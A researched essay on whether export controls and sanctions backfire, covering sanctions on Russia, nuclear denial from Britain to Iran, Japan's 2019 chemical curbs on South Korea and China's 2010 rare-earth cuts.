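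The 2007 American rule led firms in China to do more research, but sanctions did not reliably have that effect in Russia. Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, in *The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia*, looked at two decades of sanctions and found that firms outside the energy sector cut investment and spent a smaller share on research, while energy firms and firms with links to oligarchs close to Putin were unaffected. The findings from China and Russia don't necessarily conflict, since sanctions on borrowing make research more expensive.

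### The export bans of 2022

According to Astrov's *The 'gift of sanctions'?*, Russia now faces more than 24,000 sanctions, about 21,000 of them imposed since the full-scale invasion. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) studied the export bans among them by matching the products each of 35 countries had banned with Russian customs records. The bans covered 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value.

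To separate the effect of the bans from the war's other effects, Egorov and colleagues compared Russia's imports of the same product from countries that had banned its export to Russia and countries that hadn't. Imports covered by a ban fell by 55% relative to the others. Imports of the banned products from countries friendly to Moscow, such as China and Turkey, more than doubled.

Russian customs records list both where a shipment came from and where its goods were made, so Egorov and colleagues could check whether Russia had found new manufacturers. It mostly had not, because almost all of the increase in imports from friendly countries consisted of goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of the increase originated in countries that had imposed the bans. Total imports of banned products still fell by 27% through 2023, so rerouting replaced only about half of the lost imports.

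CoCom had given its members a common list, but the sanctions on Russia relied on separate lists that left gaps. The European list was similar to the British one but had little in common with those of Australia, Canada or Taiwan.

Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their output compared with other firms, and the loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022. Firms in science and technology lost about 20%. The state didn't rescue the affected firms as it had rescued the large companies after 2014. Their chance of winning a public contract in a given year fell by 2.4 percentage points, and the value of their contracts fell by 31%. Competitors didn't make up the lost production, and the firms' customers and suppliers also lost sales.

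This is strong evidence that leaky bans can still hurt. But it covers less than two years, too short a time for Russia to have built many new factories, so it can't rule out a later backfire. Some of the 14% may also reflect the many Western companies that left Russia by choice.

Russian sources are more optimistic. bne IntelliNews' *Western sanctions against Russia miscalculated their impact* quotes a report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, according to which industry had recovered from the sanctions by mid-2023. Both accounts could be true, because war spending can raise total production while firms that lost their foreign inputs fall behind. Total output would then be a poor measure of the technology Russia can still obtain.

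### What the restrictions cost exporters

Restrictions on Moscow have also cost the countries that impose them. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. Washington applied its rules more strictly than its allies did, so foreign competitors could take many of the sales that American firms lost.

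*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, the Census Bureau paper, studies how the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia affected the exporters. Affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended. They also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Counting only lost sales of the restricted goods therefore misses some of the cost.

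Europe had far more at stake than the United States. In 2014 the European Union traded ten times as much in goods with Russia. Between 2013 and 2015, exports to Russia as a share of total exports fell by 0.24% for the United States and by an average of 2.8% for EU countries, according to the *Russian Sanctions Report*. Much of that decline came from Russia's recession and the weak rouble, but it gave European governments a reason to move cautiously.

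### All at once or in steps

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a large history of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott argue that governments should impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers, make new alliances and rally its public.

The game above can be used to estimate that time. Suppose the restricting state denies 15% of the target's supply for five years, then imposes a complete, permanent ban. If the target expects the ban, it starts building at once and has its factories ready when the ban begins. Otherwise it starts only in year 5, because a 15% restriction is below the level that triggers building.

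| Policy | Target's total |
|---|---|
| Complete ban from year 0 | 236 |
| 15% denial, then a surprise ban in year 5 | 487 |
| 15% denial, then a ban the target expected | 584 |

Waiting five years lets the target import another 348 units. It also produces 97 units itself, but only if it has had warning. A state that must begin with mild restrictions therefore does less damage to its own aims if the target doesn't expect them to tighten. That expectation is hard to prevent when the mild restrictions are a punishment.

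Russia's payment system supports Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's argument. Without the warnings of 2014, Russia would have found it much harder to replace Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT at home in a few weeks. The Enough Project's *Five Lessons from a Sanctions Practitioner* suggests that no sanctions may be better than symbolic ones that officials don't really mean, since targets find ways to blunt them.

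The 2022 export bans, however, suggest that time to prepare is worth much less when the target can't make the substitute anyway. After eight years of warning, Russian manufacturers still couldn't do without Western parts, and firms' stocks of imported goods didn't noticeably delay their losses. The bans also came in steps, though nearly two-thirds arrived in the first few months. Imports of the banned goods were down by 32% in the second quarter of 2022 and by 72% at the end of 2023, so enforcement and later additions may have mattered as much as the initial bans.

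Full-strength sanctions may also have been impossible in 2014. Russia's economy was twice the size of all the other economies under major American sanctions combined, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Russian companies mattered to world markets. Demanding too much of the European members could have broken up the coalition, as the dispute over the pipeline nearly had.

Officials who favoured imposing sanctions in steps also wanted to have something left to threaten. Victoria Nuland, then the State Department's top official for Europe, told senators that sanctions were working partly because the West stood ready to toughen them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Evaluating Western Sanctions on Russia* (2016). Daniel Fried, a former American sanctions coordinator, made the same case to Canadian legislators in testimony published by openparliament.ca, saying the West still had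 "escalatory headroom". An obvious objection is that Moscow invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite that headroom.

The threat of sanctions may have been too vague to deter Russia. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) model a dispute in which each side compares a negotiated settlement with its losses from war. A credible threat of sanctions increases Russia's expected losses from war and so makes a settlement more likely. They calculate that if the West had credibly threatened in 2021 to respond to a Russian attack with the sanctions of 2024, the risk of war would have returned to its level before 2014.

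That risk was small in the model to begin with. Ukraine bought much less from Russia after 2014, so it had less to lose from a war and therefore less reason to make concessions, but this raised the probability of war by only a little more than five percentage points. Mayer and colleagues also used information about the war that nobody had in 2021, and they assumed that Moscow would have believed the threat, although the mild response to Crimea had given it reason not to.

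Holding measures back therefore makes more sense for a state that wants to prevent an attack than for one that only wants to deprive a rival of technology.

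## Denying nuclear technology

Governments have tried harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than of any other technology, and some proposals for controlling AI take that effort as their model. A country can make a bomb from uranium, which it must enrich to raise the share of the isotope that works in a weapon, or from plutonium, which it makes in a reactor and separates from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Civilian power programmes use much of the same equipment, so suppliers don't ban it outright. They sell listed goods only under conditions, such as inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and are most reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and commits all but five of its members not to build the bomb.

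Nobody sells finished bombs, so the target starts with none, and its first few matter far more than later ones. A restriction on nuclear technology therefore backfires if it causes the target to get a bomb sooner, or to build one it would not otherwise have built.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

In 1943 Britain merged its atomic research into the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. In return, the Quebec Agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill promised a full exchange of information, according to the Nuclear Museum. The two leaders kept the agreement secret, and most members of Congress didn't know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law, usually called the McMahon Act, forbade Americans to give any other country, including allies, information about making nuclear materials or weapons.

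When Britain lost access to American factories and data, it still had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb, and one of those scientists, William Penney, led its design. In 1948 Washington agreed to share some information again, partly because it wanted uranium ore from the Belgian Congo that Britain had a claim to. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

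Britain would probably have built the bomb without the McMahon Act. By the end of 1945 the government had set up a research centre and approved a reactor to make plutonium, and the military chiefs asked for a stock of bombs in January 1946. But the Act strengthened the position of ministers who didn't want to depend on Washington. The best evidence that a more generous American policy could have made a difference is a plan the two governments discussed in 1949 for American factories to make bombs for both countries. The talks ended after the arrest in early 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

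Britain's success in building its own weapons eventually ended the restriction. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the next year Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with it again. By then the United States had little left to withhold, and it could learn from British work in return. A rival could not expect the same treatment, but the case shows that developing a substitute can give a country bargaining power as well as its own supply.

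### Pakistan and the gaps in the lists

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, asked the country's scientists for a bomb in January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India and the half of its population that became Bangladesh. India's first nuclear test in 1974 made the project more urgent. Pakistan originally planned to make plutonium and signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant, but France pulled out in 1978 under American pressure.

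By then Pakistan was also working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch firm that worked for the European enrichment company Urenco, had gone home at the end of 1975 with the names of parts suppliers and designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to the National Security Archive, American officials had persuaded West European allies in 1960 to put new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, because a country could use the technology to make bomb material in secret. Secrecy did little to stop Khan, who could read the documents at work.

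The suppliers' lists covered purpose-built nuclear equipment but missed many ordinary industrial goods. Khan's buyers therefore bought the parts for a plant separately from many European companies, often through intermediaries. A British firm legally sold them electrical units, and Britain added these to its control list in 1978 only after a member of Parliament had asked about the sale. China also helped in the early 1980s by giving Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for at least two bombs and the design of a weapon China had already tested, according to the Washington Institute.

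American sanctions on Pakistan lasted less than three years. Washington cut off most aid in April 1979 under a law penalizing countries that import enrichment equipment, but in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions and approved a $3.2 billion aid package. From 1985 another law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) reviews American efforts in Pakistan, Iran, Brazil and South Korea and concludes that the United States had hardly been "steadfast".

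Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the second half of the 1980s, about 15 years after Bhutto's decision, and it tested its first in 1998. The controls didn't provoke the programme, because Bhutto had started it before the main suppliers agreed on their lists of controlled exports. Washington gained Pakistan's help in Afghanistan by waiving its sanctions. Since Pakistan was already pursuing the bomb, keeping the sanctions in place could hardly have made it want one more, and might have slowed the programme.

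### Controls on an ageing technology

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better secrecy would only have delayed Pakistan, which started from stolen designs. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied how 20 countries developed centrifuges and concludes that nearly any state can now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that suppliers could realistically control. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 countries developed centrifuges without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news article about the study, puts the number at 14.

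In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says he also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge a bomb-maker needs has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved, so building one no longer requires the best workshops in the world. The remaining difficulty is managing a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do.

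The time it takes to develop centrifuge enrichment varies widely. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, less than three years after Khan came home. Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985 and bought designs from Khan's smuggling network two years later, but didn't start its main enrichment plant until 2007. Libya bought much of its equipment from the same network and gave it all up in 2003 without having enriched a useful amount of uranium. Foreign help evidently didn't guarantee a quick programme, and if Kemp is right about the 13 or 14 others, a programme could succeed without it.

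People also carry technical knowledge across borders. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe improved the centrifuge while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents found him, and he agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. The United States and the countries behind Urenco based their own centrifuges on the results. The design that Khan took from the Netherlands thus came from research that the West had acquired from a Soviet project.

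Supply controls therefore lose force as a technology ages, because more countries can make it, and in less time. In the game above, a restriction backfires when it denies up to 13.9% of supply if a substitute takes ten years to build, and up to 32.4% if it takes two. The argument assumes that the required standard stays fixed. A country that wants a bomb can use a 1960s centrifuge, but one that wants to compete with the best current machines has to keep up as they improve.

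Kemp's method covers only countries that had centrifuge programmes. States that were put off by the obstacles and built nothing would not be among the 20, so the record probably overstates how easy the task was. Building a working centrifuge is also a much smaller task than building a plant that can supply a weapon. Kemp accepts that controls still help against high-performance centrifuges and other ways of making bomb material. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds that controls make states spend time solving problems that a supplier would otherwise have solved for them. Both see controls as slowing countries down rather than stopping them.

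Most countries that could make bomb material never built a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges and stopped there. Kemp infers that motives now matter more than technology, and that governments should address the threats and the desire for status that make leaders want the bomb. His work doesn't explain why so many capable countries held back. One possible explanation is that they feared what their protector would do.

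### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some 20,000 troops from the country. Park doubted that the Americans would still defend South Korea against the North. France agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, which would have let it separate plutonium.

Washington learned of the programme and pressed both South Korea and France over the sale. It threatened to hold up loans for a nuclear power station that South Korea was buying from an American company, and hinted that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976, about five years after the programme began. Without the threats, it would most likely have bought the plant, since France was willing to sell and Park still had the same reason for wanting it.

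Taiwan had begun weapons work earlier, after China tested its first bomb in 1964. Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor, which started running in 1973, and Taiwanese scientists began building a small reprocessing laboratory. Taiwan relied on the United States for protection against China and for fuel for its nuclear power stations. When inspectors and American intelligence found signs of weapons work in 1976, Taiwan promised to stop, and the following year the United States made it dismantle some of its equipment. Some work continued in secret until 1988, when a senior Taiwanese scientist defected to the United States with evidence and the Americans forced Taiwan to shut the reactor down.

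Threats stopped both the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, but stopping Taiwan's took 12 years, two interventions and an informer. South Korean scientists also did small, undeclared experiments with bomb materials in 1982 and 2000, but never came close to making a weapon. Their government revealed the experiments in 2004.

Denying supplies makes a substitute more valuable, whereas a penalty of this kind, which falls only on a country that builds a substitute, makes building one more expensive. In the game above, the programme costs 260 and the trigger level is 30% denial. A penalty that added 100 to that cost would raise the trigger level to about 72%. The threat could hardly work, however, if the country expected the penalty whether or not it built the substitute.

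### Threats that leave no record

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have succeeded far more often than the visible cases of South Korea and Taiwan suggest. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws requiring sanctions on countries that pursued the bomb, and the United States began to apply them regularly. Leaders could then foresee the sanctions a weapons programme would bring, and those who depended most on American trade, aid or protection decided not to start one. Since then, according to Miller, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have kept many others from beginning.

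Nicholas Miller of Brown University combines a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, which fits his argument. South Korea and Taiwan both started before sanctions laws made American threats credible, and this helps to explain why they had to be stopped partway.

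A selection effect hides this success. Suppose 20 countries want the bomb, and 12 depend so heavily on the United States that they would give in to sanctions, while the other eight wouldn't give in to anything.

| American policy | Countries that start a programme | Programmes that sanctions stop | Apparent success rate | Countries that end up without a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that all 20 believe | 8 | 0 | 0% | 12 |
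| Sanctions that nobody expects | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12 |

Both policies prevent 12 bombs. If everyone believes the threat, the 12 dependent countries never start a programme and the United States imposes sanctions only on the eight that will defy them, so every imposed sanction fails. If the sanctions come as a surprise, 60% of them succeed, but the dependent countries have wasted money on programmes they had to abandon. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would conclude that the better policy didn't work. Bapat and Kwon's model of economic sanctions predicts the same pattern.

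Miller's argument implies that Iran and North Korea, the obvious examples of states that built up their own nuclear industries under sanctions, are a biased sample for judging whether sanctions backfire. Only isolated regimes with little to lose defy a credible threat, and they would have resisted most other policies too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gained members in the same years, and Jenkins thinks that its parties saw a shared interest in preserving it and didn't want an arms race with their neighbours. A statistical link between dependence on the United States and restraint could reflect American protection as well as the fear of losing it, because a country that Washington defends has less need of its own bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both tried to build the bomb while under American protection and gave way when Washington put that protection in doubt, which helps to separate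 the two explanations. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, the scholar Julia MacDonald calls Miller's case for the role of sanctions convincing.

Selling civilian nuclear technology can strengthen threats to cut off a country's fuel and foreign loans. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article by Miller, finds that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb than countries without it. A power programme gives a country some of the knowledge it would need, but it also attracts inspectors and makes a cut-off more painful. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann concluded instead that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes. If Miller is right, sales preserve leverage that a ban would use up, but the leverage helps only if the supplier is willing to use it. The United States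 used it against Taiwan but, for most of the 1980s, declined to use it against Pakistan.

### Iraq after Osirak

Israel tried a more direct form of denial. In 1975 France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents damaged the reactor's parts in France in 1979, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it had started running. France then refused to rebuild it.

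Using new Iraqi sources, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It caused Saddam to set up a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. But without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium, which was harder and took longer. Although they worked very inefficiently, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb ten years after the attack.

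Iraq's nuclear programme had employed 400 scientists and cost $400 million before the attack on Osiraq, and it grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison to work on it. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Iraq still obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger.

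The main dispute is over what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the attack Reiter considers the best argued, holds that Iraq failed to get a bomb by 1991 because losing the reactor forced it onto the harder route. Reiter answers that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. According to one American estimate made soon after the attack, the reactor would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for a single bomb, even if Iraq had evaded every inspection. French technicians worked there every day and would probably have noticed any attempt to make plutonium, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

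Iraq might then have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts this but thinks the attack brought the programme forward. The disagreement is partly about a baseline date, as in the game above, and the evidence for that date is poor. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, which would put the start of the weapons effort before the attack. The source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq had no real programme before 1981, which makes the attack's effect in driving Iraq towards a weapon look much larger.

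Judgments of the attack on Osirak also depend on when they are made. In 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and a plan for 1,000. Jafar thought they would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995. But Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed, and UN inspectors found and dismantled the programme. If he had waited five years to invade, the attack on Osirak might now be the standard example of a backfire.

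### Iran after the strikes of 2025

Iran was much closer to a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), it already had enough enriched uranium for several weapons, though if it had decided to build them, it would probably have needed from several months to more than a year to make a warhead and fit it to a missile. Iran says its programme is peaceful. According to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Braun and Chyba call this kind of position latent proliferation, in which a country develops the capabilities for a weapon while at least appearing to obey the treaty.

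In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still certifying that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits step by step in 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Penalizing a country while it is complying gives it little reason to continue, so the American withdrawal is more likely to have backfired than the earlier sanctions.

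The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed in September on a procedure for resuming inspections, and cancelled that agreement in November after the agency's board passed a critical resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). By then inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites.

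In February 2026 satellite images showed the agency regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began. The agency can no longer say how much remains or where it is. It also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran has declared. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged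 power station at Bushehr.

Jeffrey Fields, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern California, warned days after the first strikes that Iran could follow Iraq's path. In an article that FlaglerLive republished in June 2025, he argued that the attack on Osirak had turned Iraq's vague nuclear ambition into a determined effort to get the bomb. The loss of inspections in Iran fits this comparison. The IAEA's report doesn't show that Iran has restarted enrichment or decided to build a weapon, but the agency can't confirm that enrichment has stopped.

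The comparison is weaker in other ways. Iraq had little in place before the attack on Osirak, so the attack could provoke a large increase in effort. Iran had already spent decades and a large part of its scientific talent on enrichment, so the strikes could provoke less extra effort and destroyed far more. Iraq also had almost ten years to build undisturbed, while the United States and Israel attacked Iran again after eight months, and a country that expects every new plant to be bombed has less reason to build one.

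However, Iran still has the engineers who built the first plants, and probably much of the enriched uranium, so it could need far less time than Iraq did. The second round of attacks may also have weakened the kind of threat that stopped South Korea and Taiwan. Those two countries could expect to be safer if they gave up their programmes, but Iran was attacked two days after a round of negotiations, so its leaders may doubt that giving up enrichment would protect them.

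Satellites can show ruined buildings, but not what Iranian engineers are doing underground. If they are rebuilding in secret, the strikes will look successful until someone finds the new plant. Iraq hid the size of its programme for almost ten years, and outsiders learned its true extent only after Iraq had lost a war.

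## Restricted materials: Japan's curbs on South Korea and China's on rare earths

Customs offices record trade in industrial materials every month, so the effects of a restriction are much easier to track than secret nuclear work.

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make chips and screens. Hydrogen fluoride cleans and etches silicon wafers, photoresist is a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits on them, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible screens. Japan's trade ministry, METI, said trust between the two countries had broken down and mentioned unspecified lapses in South Korea's export controls. The two governments were also in dispute over South Korean court rulings that Japanese firms must compensate people forced to work during the Second World War (BSS/AFP, *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports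 to South Korea*, 2019).

### Licences instead of a ban

Japan still allowed exports of the chemicals, but from 4 July 2019 exporters could no longer use bulk licences, which usually covered three years of sales, and needed a licence for each contract. METI's notice of 1 July also moved their applications from regional offices to the ministry's headquarters. In *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft*, CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, complained that Korean officials had misunderstood the change. CISTEC said it covered only chemicals whose specifications appear on international control lists, and that approval would not always take 90 days.

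Licensing let Japanese officials decide how much to deny without announcing it. They soon approved exports of photoresist and polyimide, but they delayed liquid hydrogen fluoride by asking for documents they require for countries under UN arms embargoes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Morita Chemical, one of two Japanese firms that dominate the market for the purest grades, waited until late December for its approval. Japan announced no denials, but it withheld almost all its hydrogen fluoride from South Korea for several months.

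*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compares Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of other products and its exports to other countries. The controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports by 87.9%, but photoresist and polyimide exports didn't fall. One reason is that the rule covered only some polyimides and only the photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Korean trade figures in Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* show the same difference between the chemicals.

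| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | Japan's share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |

### Which chemicals South Korea replaced

South Korean chipmakers first turned to Taiwan for hydrogen fluoride. By January 2020 the Korean company Soulbrain was mass-producing a liquid form about as pure as the Japanese product, and SK Materials began making the gas form in June.

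They could move so fast because most of the knowledge already existed. Mizuho Bank's 2023 analysis of the curbs notes that Samsung and SK Hynix must have known the risk of depending on Japan since at least the 2011 earthquake, which interrupted supplies. But Japanese imports were the most efficient choice, and testing another supplier's chemical meant stopping a working production line, which became worthwhile only after the curbs.

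Evidence from company accounts fits this explanation. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that listed Korean firms capable of making the restricted materials bought more plant and equipment rather than raising their research spending, and their sales rose. Government subsidies for local production didn't increase research either, though they were associated with higher profits. Testing only for a rise in research, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 American rule, would have missed this investment.

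Photoresist was much harder to replace. The Korean firm Dongjin Semichem began mass production only at the end of 2022, and the three Japanese companies TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu still held 97% of the market for EUV photoresist in 2025, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025). They also kept their customers by producing it outside Japan. JSR probably supplied South Korea from Belgium, and TOK started making EUV photoresist in South Korea in 2021. In September 2026 TOK completed another Korean plant, worth 101 billion won, or $73 million (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Import figures don't count these sales as Japanese, so they exaggerate how far South Korea has reduced its reliance on Japanese firms.

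Polyimide caused little trouble, because Korean production was already well advanced before the curbs.

South Korea also depends on China for the raw material of its new hydrogen fluoride industry. Borecraft's blog post *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock* (2026) puts the Chinese share at around 90% and says the dependence moved from Japan to China. That is partly right, but China already supplied 63% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018. South Korea now does the final purification itself and relies on other countries for an earlier step that more of them could perform.

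### After the curbs ended

Japan restored bulk licences for all three chemicals on 23 March 2023. By then, Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost about 6 billion yen a year in Korean sales, by the newspaper Nikkei's estimate, and Mizuho Bank predicted that they wouldn't win those sales back. Chipmakers avoid changing the materials in an established production recipe because any change can spoil the chips.

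The trade figures since then support that prediction. South Korea bought about $67 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking in 2018. In 2024, its imports from all countries totaled only $60 million, so Japanese sellers cannot have regained their earlier level of sales. They still dominate the supply of the dry form of the chemical, which is needed to make the most advanced chips.

Park's model, in which a temporary ban brings in suppliers who stay, describes the hydrogen fluoride case well. But in the model, the buyer stays with the new supplier because competition has made the product cheap, whereas Korean chipmakers stayed because switching back would have meant paying for the tests again. Trade professor Jeong In-gyo told Asia Business Daily that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for what it could have bought for 100, so Korean buyers may not have gained as much as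 the buyer in the model. No newcomer was good enough to enter the market for EUV photoresist, and Park expects a ban to do the seller less harm in that case.

Because chip factories need only a fixed amount of hydrogen fluoride, Japan lost customers and leverage. A second round of curbs on hydrogen fluoride would now do little damage, except to supplies of the dry form, but a real embargo on EUV photoresist might still stop Korean factories.

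### China's rare earth cuts of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, lamps, batteries and catalysts. Most are fairly common in the ground, but their chemistry is so similar that separating them takes many steps, and the ores often contain radioactive thorium. China's share of the world's mined output rose from 27% in 1990 to 98% in 2009, helped by low costs, lax environmental rules and state support.

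In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and reports soon followed that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. World prices rose tenfold for terbium and 45-fold for cerium, and peaked in 2011. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization. It ruled against China in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in 2015.

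Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how China's curbs affected the industries that use rare earths. They measured each industry's exposure by the quantity of rare earths in its products, including those in bought-in parts, and by how hard each metal is to replace. Battery makers were the heaviest users. The researchers then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and had the AI model GPT-4 assign each to an industry (a golf-ball rubber made with neodymium went to sporting goods) and pick out those that help a maker use less of the metals or replace them.

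After 2010, patents of this kind surged outside China, rising more than the industries' other patents. Exports also grew faster in exposed industries than in other industries of the same country. In an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, exports grew an extra 0.35 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018, or about 3% in total. The gain was largest in Europe and Japan. China's exposed industries, which still had plenty of rare earths, had no similar gain.

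Suppose each motor a company makes contains $10 worth of dysprosium. A restriction raises the price tenfold, so the same amount costs $100, and the company redesigns the motor to need half as much. When the price returns to its old level, the dysprosium costs $5 a motor. The company has paid for the research, but its motors are now cheaper to make than before the restriction.

The 3% is a comparison between industries, so it doesn't show that exporters as a whole did better than they would have without the cuts. Demand for electric cars and wind turbines was also rising in those years and could have lifted the same industries, though China would then have gained too. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a trade model in which firms can redirect their research. In the model, this research offsets almost all of other countries' losses, while China still gains modestly from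 selling at higher prices. If firms could not redirect their research, the industries that use rare earths would have shifted strongly to China. The WTO panel had concluded that the quotas served industrial policy, but they failed to attract those industries.

By contrast, *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025), which covers 168 product groups from 2007 to 2023, links buyers' exposure to risky supply with weaker export strength. Both findings can be right if insecure supply generally weakens a country's exports and a sudden shock still pushes its firms to use less of the material.

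### Why refining stayed in China

The high prices also led companies to open mines and refineries, but few succeeded. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt and shut it in 2015. The Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013, six years after the government approved its plant there. Both ran below planned capacity. Mountain Pass restarted in 2018 under a new owner, MP Materials, with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder.

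China's share of mining has since fallen to about 60%, but the country still refined more than 91% of the world's rare earths in 2024. Refining is dirtier and more difficult than mining. China also has the only developed deposits of the clays that are the cheapest source of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium.

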